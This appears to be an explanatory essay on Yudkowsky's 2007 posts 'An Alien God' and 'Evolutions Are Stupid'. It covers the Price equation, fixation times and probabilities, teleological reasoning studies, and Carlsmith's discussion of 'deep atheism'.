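# Yudkowsky's "An Alien God" and "Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)"

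## The two essays and the biology they assume

*An Alien God* and *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* are two short essays on natural selection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, wrote in 2007 for Overcoming Bias, a blog about human reasoning and its errors. The biology in them is standard. Yudkowsky used results from population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change, to argue against a view of evolution that he thought was common among people who accept the theory without having studied it.

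Yudkowsky published *An Alien God* on 2 November 2007 at 06:57 UTC and *Evolutions Are Stupid* on 3 November at 15:45, according to the archive of GreaterWrong (2007), a mirror of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the posts. Between them, on the evening of 2 November, he published a third essay, *The Wonder of Evolution* (2007). The three essays depend heavily on each other, so the middle one needs some attention too.

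The posts reappeared in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an ebook of around 340 of Yudkowsky's blog posts that his employer, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), released in March 2015. The third of its six books, *The Machine in the Ghost*, deals with minds, goals and concepts. It opens with *The Simple Math of Evolution*, a sequence of twelve essays. The three essays from early November come first, in their original order. The sequence omits a 4 November follow-up on mathematical limits to selection.

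In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky accepts that living things look designed and that some process shaped them to function. But the process has no mind, plan or concern for its products. He uses a rattlesnake's rattle, the human retina and a parasitic wasp to try to show that people will predict its results wrongly if they ask what a sensible or kind designer would do.

In *Evolutions Are Stupid*, the quantitative companion to *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky argues that natural selection is simple enough for biologists to calculate how poorly it performs. He describes it as extremely slow and unable to plan ahead or copy a good trick from one species to another. It still produced all the complex life on Earth, and he thinks we can understand that life only if we take these limits into account.

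### Genes, alleles and fitness

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how an organism develops. Parents pass copies to their offspring, and the copying is very accurate. Yudkowsky uses a figure of one error per hundred million DNA letters per generation. Such an error, called a mutation, can turn one version of a gene, or allele, into another. Mutations are random in the sense that they do not arise because they would be useful. Most do harm or make no difference.

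When an allele causes its carriers to leave more offspring than their neighbours, copies of it make up a larger share of the next generation. This change in gene frequencies is natural selection, and it requires nothing else.

The fitness of an allele is the expected number of offspring of a carrier, relative to a non-carrier. Geneticists write it as 1 + s, where s is the selection coefficient. If carriers have 3% more offspring on average, s is 0.03. It is easy to confuse this difference in offspring with a difference in a trait. Brian Macker pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid* that a gene that makes an animal 1% faster than all its rivals may let it win every race, so s could increase by far more than 1%.

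An allele reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. The economist Robin Hanson, a fellow contributor to the blog, asked in the comments whether this really meant every member. Yudkowsky replied that he believed it did in the equations, and that the standard is less extreme than it sounds because nearly everyone can have a complex organ only if each gene it requires is even closer to universal. An eye probably depends on at least 100 genes. If each were independently present in 99% of the population, only about 37% of individuals (0.99 to the 100th power) would have the full set. With 1,000 genes, roughly one individual in 23,000 would.

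In sexual species, each parent passes on half of its genes in a fresh mixture, a reshuffling called recombination. An allele therefore does not stay with the same genes for long, and its fitness is an average over all the combinations of other genes in which it occurs.

### Selection as a covariance

In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky writes that evolution runs on "a systematic correlation" between how different genes construct organisms and how many copies of those genes reach the next generation. He words it this way to leave no room for an outside judge, since a gene that spreads does so because of its own effects.

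George Price published an exact version of this statement, now called the Price equation, in 1970. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), written two weeks after these two essays, Yudkowsky named it as his candidate for the most important equation in evolutionary biology.

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Sort the parents into types. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the parents, has the value zᵢ for some trait, and leaves wᵢ offspring per head. Write w̄ for the average number of offspring in the whole population. The share of the next generation that descends from type i is then qᵢwᵢ/w̄. If offspring have the same trait value as their parents, the mean of the trait changes by the sum, over all types, of qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1)zᵢ. That sum is the covariance of offspring number and trait, divided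 by average offspring number:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Covariance is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other.

To illustrate the equation, consider ten asexual organisms, four with a certain allele and six without. Let z be 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest, so that the mean of z is the frequency of the allele, 0.4. Each carrier leaves three offspring, each non-carrier leaves two, and the parents die.

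- Average number of offspring: (4 × 3 + 6 × 2) / 10 = 2.4
- Average of w × z: (4 × 3) / 10 = 1.2
- Covariance: 1.2 − 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.24
- Change in frequency: 0.24 / 2.4 = 0.1

The allele should go from 40% to 50%, and a head count agrees: 12 of the 24 offspring have it.

Because the covariance is divided by w̄, multiplying everyone's offspring by the same factor doesn't change how much a gene's frequency rises. Suppose one animal's heroic act doubles everybody's offspring, so that carriers leave six and non-carriers four. The covariance and the average both double, so the frequency still rises by exactly 0.1. Yudkowsky makes this point with a "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction. The rescue benefits carriers and non-carriers alike, so it doesn't increase the gene's frequency.

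The example also shows that *An Alien God* is imprecise in saying "correlation" rather than "covariance". In the ten organisms, having the allele correlates perfectly with the number of offspring, because every carrier leaves three and every non-carrier leaves two. If the advantage were 3% instead of 50%, the correlation would still be perfect, but the allele's frequency would rise only from 40% to 40.7%. The change depends on covariance, which reflects how large the differences in reproduction are, while correlation measures only how reliably the two things go together. Yudkowsky emphasizes this distinction in the later essay but does not mention that he had used "correlation" two weeks earlier.

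Yudkowsky's word "systematic" holds up better, because it rules out covariance that arises by chance. With only ten organisms, a falling tree could kill three non-carriers and produce a large covariance. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that biologists who want to isolate selection take an expectation over the possible outcomes, so that such accidents cancel.

The short form of the equation assumes that transmission is unbiased, meaning that offspring do not differ systematically from their parents in the trait. The full form has a second term for the cases where they do:

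w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here E is an average over the parents and Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring. If copying errors remove the allele from two of the carriers' twelve offspring, the second term cancels most of the gain from selection, and the allele ends at 10 in 24, or 41.7%. Yudkowsky uses height as an example. Better food can make a population taller without changing its genes, and that growth belongs in the second term.

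Van Veelen and colleagues are unimpressed by the equation. They compare it to the footballer's remark that you win by scoring more goals than the other side, which is true but unhelpful. Frank agrees that the equation is a mathematical tautology but sees nothing wrong with that, since much of mathematics consists in writing the same thing in a more revealing way. Gardner treats it as a definition of selection and explicitly not as a prediction, which seems the right way to take it here. The equation gives a precise version of Yudkowsky's claim about what selection is, but it can't be used to calculate how many generations a given allele needs to spread. For that he needs models with further assumptions.

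### Why "evolutions" in the plural

In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky counts as many evolutions as there are reproducing populations, because rabbit genes become more or less common among rabbits, and fox genes among foxes. A gene that helps foxes catch rabbits can spread among foxes while a gene that helps rabbits escape spreads among rabbits, and no overall process weighs the two. *Evolutions Are Stupid* adds that one species' adaptations don't improve the design of another, so a new snake venom does nothing for foxes.

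Gardner makes a compatible point. Every covariance of this kind is calculated over an "arena", the set of individuals whose values are averaged, and ordinarily the arena is a single biological population. A rabbit gene has no frequency among foxes, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is becoming more common there.

Tim Tyler, another commenter on the second essay, strongly disliked the plural "evolutions". He argued that "evolution" is singular for good reason, because the species of the biosphere live in an ever-deepening symbiosis and none of them evolves in isolation. He expected the plural to do little except annoy biologists.

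Tyler is right that species do not evolve in isolation, but this is a weaker objection to the plural "evolutions" than he supposed. Foxes are part of the environment of rabbits, so they affect how many offspring each kind of rabbit leaves, and this changes the values of w. The copies still accumulate in separate pools, which is all the plural requires. Another commenter, Mike Johnson, raised what looks like a more serious exception, horizontal gene transfer, in which a gene passes from one organism to another outside reproduction. Johnson thought it trivial for mammals. It is common among bacteria, sometimes across species, so the claim that one evolution cannot borrow from another is false for them. The plural is still a fair description for foxes, rabbits and snakes.

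### "The Wonder of Evolution"

The essay between the two starts from a regress. If an intelligent agent designed nature, we must explain who designed the agent, and so on. There must therefore be a first optimizer that nobody designed. An optimizer is anything that reliably finds rare, well-functioning arrangements among a huge number of useless ones. For Yudkowsky, natural selection ends the regress because it is crude enough to start without a designer. In his view, we should not expect the first optimizer to be clever, and it is remarkable that it works at all.

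Yudkowsky reports that when he describes selection as slow, random and blind, people tell him he sounds like a creationist, since creationists say that nobody could assemble a watch by shaking its parts in a box. He agrees about the watch but replies that evolution doesn't work that way. Complicated machinery arises in small steps or through the reuse of older machinery for a new purpose. For example, squirrels jump between trees, their distance depends partly on their aerodynamics, and flying squirrels can glide. He suggests that if all birds vanished, the descendants of flying squirrels might have proper wings in ten million years, without passing through a stage at which half a wing was useless.

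That leaves a harder version of the objection, which concerns machines whose parts all need each other. Proponents of intelligent design hold that no natural mechanism can fully account for such interlocking complexity. Yudkowsky replies with a schematic history:

1. Allele A appears. It is a little useful on its own, and it spreads to the whole population.
2. Allele B appears. It is useful only together with A, but A is now everywhere, so B spreads too.
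3. A modified version, A*, appears. It depends on B, which is no handicap any more, and it replaces A.
4. Allele C appears, which needs A* and B, followed by B*, which needs A* and C.

Removing any part of the finished machine breaks it, although each step that produced it was a small improvement on a working system. The process can also run in reverse, with one part becoming slightly less dependent on another until a part can be removed safely.

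The order of events matters because recombination separates B from A in a sexual population, so B helps only those individuals that happen to inherit both. Yudkowsky supposes that B gives a 5% advantage in the presence of A and none otherwise. While only 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%. He conceded to his commenters that A need not reach fixation first, since selection for B is already significant once 50% of the population has A. By the same calculation, the average advantage of B is then 2.5%.

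The argument works well against a claim of impossibility, because a single possible route refutes it. It does not establish which route any real organ took, and Yudkowsky admits that biologists cannot always reconstruct one. His main example is DNA and the ribosome, the cell's machine for turning genetic instructions into proteins, each of which is useless without the other. But RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can both store information and fold into shapes that drive chemical reactions. It stores information less well than DNA and drives reactions less well than proteins, as one would expect of an early, makeshift A.

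A reader of *An Alien God* offered a more everyday parallel. Machine shops use lathes and mills to make more lathes and mills, but people made the first ones with cruder tools that nobody bothers with today. The comparison shows more clearly than the letters A, B and C that the early support may disappear completely, leaving parts that look as if they could only have arrived together.

Yudkowsky's confidence about RNA varies within a few paragraphs. He writes that "we do know how it happened", that RNA was "almost certainly" the original A, and that the first replicator of all "may well have been" a strand of RNA. He also allows that it could have been a self-sustaining chemical cycle or a pattern in clay. The weaker wording is more appropriate for the first replicator. He is firm that natural selection cannot explain that replicator, since selection is a trend among things that already copy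 themselves. In his account, the first replicating molecule arose purely by accident and copied itself very badly, but this had to happen only once, and there were many tide pools where it could.

A commenter on *The Wonder of Evolution* worried that this might look like passing the buck, and suggested that the chemical precursors of replicators could just as well count as part of evolution. Price's equation needs only parents, descendants and some degree of resemblance between them. Yudkowsky later argued, in discussing corporations, that selection accumulates only for as long as heredity lasts. By that reasoning, a chemical system that partly copied itself for a few rounds would undergo a little selection, but its effects would soon be lost. If so, the line between accident and evolution was probably less sharp than he drew it.

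## Design without a designer: the argument of "An Alien God"

Yudkowsky begins *An Alien God* with an observation that theologians had long used as evidence for a creator: living things look as if someone made them for a purpose. A rabbit's legs suit running, and a fox's jaws suit tearing. The English clergyman William Paley compared such things to a watch, from which anyone would infer a watchmaker. Yudkowsky agrees that chance alone can't explain them. His case against Paley's conclusion has roughly four steps:

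1. Living things contain real design. Their parts fit together and do jobs.
2. The designs work against each other, and many cause suffering that would cost almost nothing to prevent.
3. One benevolent planner would not produce this pattern. Separate gene pools, each filling up with whichever genes leave the most copies, would.
4. So the source of the design has no mind and no foresight, and no creature has an advocate anywhere in the process.

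Readers objected mostly to step 3.

### Foxes, rabbits and toasters

Yudkowsky says no sensible engineer would give a toaster oven one part to send electricity to the coils and another to stop it. Yet foxes seem built to catch rabbits, and rabbits to escape foxes. Taken at face value, this favours several rival gods over a single one. Yudkowsky guesses that nobody ever counted it as evidence for Hinduism over Christianity.

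A commenter replied that David Hume had, though not entirely seriously. In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the sceptic Philo asks why several deities might not have combined to make a world, as many people combine to build a ship. Philo later considers a good and an evil power in conflict, another idea that Yudkowsky wonders about, but ends up preferring the view that the source of things is indifferent to good and ill. This view is close to step 4, and Hume's book appeared eighty years before Darwin published a mechanism for it.

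A commenter called Celeriac objected that toasters do contain opposed parts. A latch holds the contact closed, and a thermostatic switch releases it. Yudkowsky answered that when he opens the latch, the power circuits don't try to reroute the current or fuse the latch shut. His answer seems right, because the latch and the thermostat have a common job, unlike foxes and rabbits, whose genes spread in separate pools. An engineer who improves one part doesn't have to defend it against the other.

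Another reader offered the better counterexample of American government's checks and balances, whose designers wanted the parts to oppose each other. A defender of a single creator could say the same of foxes and rabbits, or could argue, as a third commenter suggested, that the creator was making art. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out either reply. But both replies add a purpose for which there is no separate evidence, whereas selection within each gene pool would lead us to expect conflict between pools. Step 3 therefore compares how well two hypotheses fit the evidence, and doesn't prove that no planner could have wanted foxes.

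### Wasps and elephants

Ichneumon wasps paralyse their prey, and their larvae then eat it alive. Darwin wrote that he could not persuade himself that a beneficent God had designed them. Yudkowsky adds the example of old elephants, which starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A wasp could anaesthetize its prey with little disadvantage to itself, and a quick death for an elephant that will never breed again would not make its genes any less common.

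Yudkowsky writes that with evolution there is "no one to argue with". A person might be persuaded to give elephants a painless death because it would take few resources, but selection only spreads genes that covary with offspring number. An elephant that has stopped breeding leaves the same number of calves whether it dies in agony or asleep, so selection does not spread a gene for a painless death. A painkilling system would probably need many genes, which chance is very unlikely to assemble, and mutations would gradually break them because selection would not remove the broken copies.

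The elephant is the better of the two examples, since it isn't clear how much a caterpillar can suffer. However, an old female elephant may still help her daughters' calves, so selection can favour a longer life after breeding ends. But it is harder to see how selection could favour a comfortable death.

### Closer to a god than to chance

Yudkowsky argues that evolution is not pure chance, because mutation is random but selection is not. Over millions of years, the effects of selection add up to something very powerful. He therefore says that theologians who credited a creator were closer to the truth than people who thought that mice arose spontaneously from straw and dirty shirts.

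Yudkowsky then lists what evolution has in common with the God of theology. It has no body, it operates everywhere in nature, it is billions of years old and nobody made it. But unlike that God, it has no mind, it is divided against itself and it isn't nice. If it were a god, he says, it would be Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" who sits at the centre of everything in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He means that evolution really did produce us, and that it is alien in the sense that no human motive, not even malice, describes it.

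One reader complained that the theology only made things more confusing. The complaint has some merit, because even an idiot god like Azathoth is a character for people to imagine behind evolution. But people rarely stop picturing a creator because someone tells them to, so a picture with fewer wrong features may help.

The essay's closing argument is weaker. Yudkowsky says that anyone who sincerely believed in a vague deity would have recognized it when Darwin described evolution, and that religious people were really waiting for their own specific God. But even a vague theist usually means something with a mind, and often something that explains why the universe exists. Evolution has no mind, and it doesn't explain the universe or, by Yudkowsky's own account, even the first replicator.

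### Helpful to whom?

Yudkowsky worries that many people who accept evolution treat it as a "magical purposefulness factory". They have learned that helpful genes spread, but they forget to ask whom the genes help. His example comes from the biologist George Williams, who observed that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes grow rattles for the benefit of people. A rattle that only protected people would not make rattle genes more common among snakes. The rattle must help the snakes that have it, perhaps by deterring predators or by drawing attacks to the tail instead of the head.

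Helping relatives can also work. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes an animal give up one unit of resources so that its brother gains three. The brother has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of the same gene from the same parent, so carriers of the gene gain 1.5 units on average for each unit lost. (A commenter noted that siblings share far more than half their genes in the ordinary sense, since most genes are the same throughout a species. The half refers to copies inherited from the same parent.)

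People also tend to argue backwards, thinking of an improvement they would like, such as the painless death for elephants, and then looking for a reason it would increase reproduction. Yudkowsky compares this to office politics, where a subordinate presents a pet project as just what the boss wanted. Natural selection doesn't start with an appealing idea and then look for a justification, so he thinks amateurs who reason this way make "wonderful and completely mistaken predictions".

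If evolution could explain any purpose, the theory would predict nothing. Yudkowsky says it would be worthless if it could explain a toaster oven as well as a tree. Darwin likewise wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that a structure formed exclusively for the good of another species would annihilate his theory. He also rejected the idea that the rattlesnake has a rattle to warn its prey.

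This rules out one kind of explanation but leaves plenty of others. One commenter complained that the proposed uses of the rattle all sounded like justifications after the fact. Another pointed out that ordinary snakes often vibrate their tails too, making a quieter buzz. The rattle could plausibly have started from this behavior, but that doesn't show whether the noise warns attackers off or draws their bite to the tail.

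### Do people really think this way?

Yudkowsky offers little evidence that people misread evolution as he describes, but psychologists have some. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) tested whether even scientists resort to "teleological" explanations, which explain things by their purpose, when they have no time to think. One statement of the kind they used is that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe, which has the same fault as the hikers' rattle. Physicists, chemists and geologists accepted such statements more often under time pressure, as did students and humanities professors. Their answers to control statements did not change in the same way, so haste alone doesn't explain the result. Rottman and colleagues (2017) call the finding robust, though they acknowledge one failure.

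Evidence also suggests that people see nature as serving humans in particular. Preston and Shin (2020), in *Anthropocentric biases in teleological thinking*, asked 137 people online to mark statements as true or false. For example, one group read that trees make oxygen so that people can breathe, while the other read that trees make it so that leopards can breathe. Across 14 such statements, participants accepted 45% of the human versions and 20% of the others. In a second study with 303 participants, the figures were 59% and 33%.

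Part of the gap may exist because leopards are an odd thing to single out. A third study suggests that people also favour the human purpose because they think of it first. When a text described how the ozone layer protects giraffes, the difference between "to protect humans" and "to protect giraffes" shrank from 1.5 points to about 0.5 on a seven-point scale.

Preston and Shin found no effect of time pressure on the design statements, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. But the time pressure was mild. They told the hurried group to aim for under two minutes, and its members took 3 minutes 42 seconds on average, only 55 seconds less than the others.

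None of this work shows that people picture a designer when they think about evolution itself, and the best evidence on that point partly contradicts Yudkowsky. For *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution* (2006), the psychologist Andrew Shtulman gave a 30-question test to 42 high school and college students and three biologists. He asked them to answer according to Darwin's theory, whether or not they believed it. Nineteen students consistently described evolution as the transformation of a whole species, in which every animal has offspring slightly better adapted than itself. Another 15 mixed this view with a few correct principles, and only eight reasoned like the biologists.

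In one question, participants had to choose which explanation of a basketball team's improvement most resembles the adaptation of a species. The right answer is that more people tried out for the same number of places. About half chose it, 22% chose players growing taller, 16% chose players improving by playing for more than one season, and 13% chose players practising harder, so the explanation based on intention was the least popular mistake. Shtulman thinks the underlying error is essentialism, the belief that all members of a species share a hidden nature, so that differences between individuals don't matter. Someone with this belief can get evolution badly wrong without imagining an Evolution Fairy, Yudkowsky's name for the supposed chooser of good ideas.

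The two diagnoses overlap, since the same 19 students said "need to", "in order to" and similar phrases three times as often as those who understood selection. But talk of purpose is a poor guide to what someone believes, since Darwin used it too. *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* locates the problem in the assumption of design, whether by an outside agent or through the organism's own needs. On this view, it is fine to say that beetles are brown for camouflage, as long as the speaker means that brown beetles survived more often. *Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013) questions whether people have a natural bias toward design at all. Infants readily tell natural things from artefacts, and indigenous peoples can have great ecological expertise without Western science lessons. Neither would be expected if everyone started out seeing nature as designed.

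There is better evidence for Yudkowsky's suggestion that people expect nature to be kinder than it is. Shtulman (2024), in *Conflicting Views of Nature and Their Impact on Evolution Understanding*, showed 165 undergraduates eight cooperative and eight competitive behaviours, each with six animals, exactly three of which behave that way. The students attributed the cooperative behaviours to 30% of the animals and the competitive ones, which included the ichneumon wasp's way of feeding its young, to 24%. For behaviour within a species, the gap was about ten percentage points.

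Students who judged more accurately also understood evolution better, with a correlation of 0.38. Shtulman acknowledges that the better understanding may have come first. The six-point gap is also small compared with the general underestimate, since the right answer was 50% for both kinds.

### Taste buds and the backward retina

Yudkowsky gives human taste as an example of poor engineering. He says a human engineer would have made taste depend on need, so that lettuce tasted delicious to anyone short of vitamins. Evolution instead gave us a liking for calories, because they were reliably scarce for our ancestors.

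A commenter objected that the body can detect which nutrients it lacks and create cravings for foods that supply them. Salt is the clearest case. In the 1930s, the psychobiologist Curt Richter removed the adrenal glands of rats, which made them lose sodium, and the rats kept themselves alive by drinking salt water. Selection presumably built this appetite because ancestral animals repeatedly ran short of salt, which fits Yudkowsky's principle that selection reflects what happened in the past. But his example goes too far if it suggests that our tastes ignore our needs. It is safer to say that evolution built no general system that makes us crave whichever nutrient we lack.

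The human retina has its light-sensitive cells at the back, behind the nerve cells that carry their signals. The nerve fibres have to pass through the retina to leave the eye, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses evolved eyes separately, with the light-sensitive cells in front and no blind spot. Yudkowsky says that our arrangement looks "simply stupid" to an engineer. He explains that evolution can't correct it because no single mutation reroutes the whole retina, and a mutation that turned the cells round without rewiring the nerves would leave the animal blind.

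Biologists have since found reasons to doubt that the arrangement is so bad. Kristian Franze and colleagues reported in 2007 that Müller cells, which run through the retina from front to back, guide light to the light-sensitive cells much like optical fibres. Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson argued in 2022 that an inverted retina saves space in small eyes, because the nerve cells fit into a gap that the eye needs anyway between its lens and its light-sensitive cells. They don't consider either orientation the correct one.

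This weakens the example more than the principle. Yudkowsky is surely right that selection can't pass through a blind generation to reach a better eye. But if the other design isn't clearly better, the human eye is not evidence of a missed improvement. The recurrent laryngeal nerve would have been a better example. It runs from the brain to the voice box by looping around an artery near the heart, a detour of several metres in a giraffe. A shorter route would plainly work, and the nerve's path makes sense only as an inheritance from fish-like ancestors without necks.

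### Does selection optimize anything?

Yudkowsky calls evolution an optimizer, which may seem strange if it has no goals. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, first published in 2008, he illustrates optimization with a car, which you would almost never get by jumbling its parts at random. He says selection "prefers" more efficient replicators. He concedes that the label is an approximation, because neither selection nor human intelligence has a consistent utility function, a single scale that ranks every outcome.

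The average number of offspring is the obvious candidate for what selection maximizes. If we treat offspring number as the trait in Price's equation, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative, so selection alone can raise the average but never lower it. But how many offspring an organism has also depends on who else is in the population, and that changes as genes spread.

Suppose that every animal leaves 2 offspring, plus a bonus of 2 multiplied by the share of the population that carries a cooperative allele. Carrying the allele reduces an animal's own offspring by 0.5. A population of only carriers averages 3.5 offspring. But non-carriers always leave 0.5 more offspring than carriers, so they spread until the allele is gone and the average is 2. In each generation, selection for the better reproducers raises the average a little, but the loss of cooperators shrinks the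 bonus, which lowers the average by four times as much.

Biologists sometimes treat an evolved organism as an agent with goals, and sometimes treat selection itself as one, a Mother Nature choosing among variants. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes these practices in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He thinks the first can be justified when an organism's traits work together toward a single end. He is much more doubtful about the second, partly because selection does not in general maximize fitness. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* also defends talk of goals as useful in some scientific contexts, but argues that genes are poor candidates for having goals because they cannot sustain themselves.

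A blunter objection is that calling something an optimization process explains nothing unless we can say what it optimizes. Gravity reliably turns clouds of hydrogen into stars, and we learn nothing more by saying that it optimizes for stars.

Yudkowsky's car example suggests an answer. A cloud of hydrogen can become a star without its atoms starting in any special order, whereas almost no arrangement of the matter in an eye can see. Selection accumulates these rare arrangements, all of which helped genes outcopy their rivals in the same pool under the conditions of the time. Those conditions keep changing, so selection has a direction at each moment but no fixed destination. It can fairly be called an "optimizer" because it reliably finds working eyes, but that does not mean it makes populations as successful as they could be.

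### Deep atheism

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) treats the wasps and elephants as signs of a broader outlook he calls deep atheism, and he takes Yudkowsky as its model. Shallow atheism, in his terms, denies an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God, while deep atheism also distrusts nature as a whole and intelligence as such.

Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning as follows. If a good God made everything, then whatever exists is good at some level, even if we can't see how. Without that God, the fact that something exists no longer implies that it is good. Good things have to be arranged in a rather particular way, like a sandcastle in a box of sand, so we should expect most things to be neither good nor bad until evidence shows otherwise. On this view, people who expect better without such evidence repeat the theist's mistake. Yudkowsky's worry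 about artificial intelligence has the same form, since he thinks a very capable mind need not be kind.

Carlsmith is sympathetic to the argument but sees gaps in it. It depends on one's values, since somebody who cares only about the absence of suffering should expect an arbitrary box of sand to be fine. It is also only a starting point, because how far to trust nature, parents or institutions is an empirical matter, and evidence can justify trust as well as distrust.

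Expecting the worst can mislead people too. Yudkowsky wrote that when the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles for small populations, the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith checked the paper Yudkowsky cites and did not find that result in it.

"An Alien God" also addresses where goodness comes from if nature is indifferent. It argues that the same process shaped human beings to care about love, friendship and pleasure. People can object to the ichneumon wasp because evolution, without aiming to, produced animals that care about what the wasp does to its prey.

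## How slowly selection works, in generations and in bits

Yudkowsky supports his claim that evolution is slow with two formulas from population genetics, one for the time a useful allele takes to spread through a population and one for the chance that it spreads at all. Both are textbook approximations, and his arithmetic is correct. But they describe one new mutation spreading on its own, and populations often adapt faster in other ways. The day after he published *Evolutions Are Stupid*, he also tried to calculate a limit on evolution in bits, but the attempt failed.

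### How long a useful allele takes to spread

The formula for the time is:

Generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is easiest to derive from the odds, meaning the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. Carriers leave 1 + s times as many offspring as non-carriers, so the odds grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation. A new mutation has one carrier, which makes the odds about 1/N. When only one non-carrier remains, the odds are about N, so they have grown by a factor of N². The number of generations t therefore satisfies (1 + s)ᵗ = N², which gives t = 2 ln(N) / ln(1 + s). For small s, ln(1 + s) is almost equal to s, so t is about 2 ln(N) / s.

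| Population | Advantage | Yudkowsky's figure | Allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3% | 768 generations | about 620 |
| 500,000 | 3% | 875 generations | about 730 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 2,763 generations | about 2,100 |

At 25 years per generation, 2,763 generations is about 69,000 years. Population size matters little because the number of generations grows only with its logarithm. Multiplying the population by five adds only 107 generations.

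Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on the original post that he didn't know offhand how to calculate the time to reach 50%. That time is half the total, or 384 generations in the first row, because the odds only have to grow from 1/N to 1. The allele takes 306 of the 768 generations to go from 1% to 99%, and spends the rest below 1% or above 99%.

Those are the stages at which the formula is least reliable, because it ignores chance. Charlesworth (2019), in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, treats them separately. An allele that survives its first generations has usually been lucky, so it gets past the rare stage faster than steady 3% growth would take it. At the other end, the last few non-carriers tend to die out early by accident. The last column of the table allows for both effects with a standard refinement, 2(ln(2Ns) + 0.58)/s, and the times fall by about a fifth. (Animals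 have two copies of each gene, so 2N would be more accurate than N, but this adds only 46 generations to the 768.)

Charlesworth also finds that the time hardly depends on dominance, the degree to which one copy of the allele has the same effect as two. The time can vary a lot from case to case, even in very large populations. Yudkowsky told a commenter that his figures were averages and that a tenfold difference either way would surprise him. That seems a fair description of their accuracy.

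### Most useful mutations die out

Yudkowsky gives a new mutation's probability of fixation as 2s, where s is its fitness advantage, so a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance. J. B. S. Haldane published this result in 1927. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) describes the branching process behind it. Each carrier has a random number of offspring with the mutation, 1 + s on average, and each of these offspring starts an independent line.

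Let P be the chance that the allele's line survives forever. The line dies out only if the line of every offspring dies out. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events, this gives:

1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)

When s is small, P is small too, and expanding the right-hand side gives P ≈ 2s. Solving the equation exactly for s = 0.03 gives 5.8% rather than 6%. A formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, which *fixation of new alleles* reproduces, also gives 5.8%.

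The chance is low because every mutation starts as a single copy. If the first carrier has an average of 1.03 offspring, it still has a 36% chance of leaving none, in which case the mutation is lost despite its 3% advantage. Still, 6% is much higher than the chance of fixation for a mutation with no effect, which is one in 100,000 in a population of 100,000.

The formula assumes a small advantage, as two commenters noticed when they tried large values of s. For s = 0.75 it gives an impossible 150%, while the full equation gives 71%. Another commenter pointed out that the formula also assumes a population of constant size and a dominant mutation. The chance is lower in a shrinking population, or if a single copy has a weaker effect.

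The formula also assumes that chance differences in offspring number are fairly small. In *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021) prove a more general version for large populations. In their version, the chance is 2s divided by the variance in offspring number. That variance is about 1 in the Poisson model. If a few individuals produce most of the young and the variance is 4, the 6% falls to 1.5%.

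### The wait for a mutation that succeeds

A particular mutation also has to occur before it can spread. At Yudkowsky's error rate of one in a hundred million, a given DNA letter mutates about once every 100 generations in a population of a million. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, the expected wait for one that does is 100/0.06, or about 1,700 generations. The spread itself then takes another 921 generations by his formula, so the wait makes up most of the total time.

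Counting the wait for the mutation, a larger population can evolve faster, although the fixation formula alone implies that it evolves slightly more slowly. In a population of ten million, the mutation occurs ten times as often as in a population of one million. The wait falls to about 170 generations and the spread takes only about 150 generations longer, so the total falls by half. The wait would also be shorter if many different mutations could have the same effect, as is often the case.

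Complex adaptations evolve even more slowly because their parts depend on each other. In Yudkowsky's example, allele B gives a 5% advantage only when allele A is present. A new copy of B has about a 10% chance of fixation if everyone has A, but only a 0.1% chance if 1% of the population has it. He therefore describes A taking a thousand generations to reach fixation, then B taking another thousand, then a modified A, and so on until a new complex adaptation exists "several million years later".

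The 0.1% is too low if A is already spreading, because it was calculated with A staying at 1%. If A has an advantage of 3%, it reaches half the population in about 150 generations, and a few lines of B will last that long by luck. The same branching model then gives B a chance of roughly 1.5%. This is still far below 10%, but it supports his concession that B can start before A reaches fixation.

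Yudkowsky's "several million years" also depends on the animal and on the number of steps. At 25 years per generation, five steps of a thousand generations each take 125,000 years. If each step needs a wait of 1,700 generations and another 900 to spread, the five take about 325,000 years. Reaching several million years would require dozens of consecutive steps.

### Faster routes

In a sexual population, many useful alleles can spread at once if they don't depend on each other, because recombination can bring together alleles that arose in different individuals. One commenter made the related point that selection tests a great many variants at once in a large population.

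Populations can also use variation they already have. Suppose the environment changes, and an allele that 1% of a population of 100,000 already carries now gives a 3% advantage. No new mutation is needed, and because the allele has a thousand copies, it is almost certain to survive. Half the population will have it in about 150 generations.

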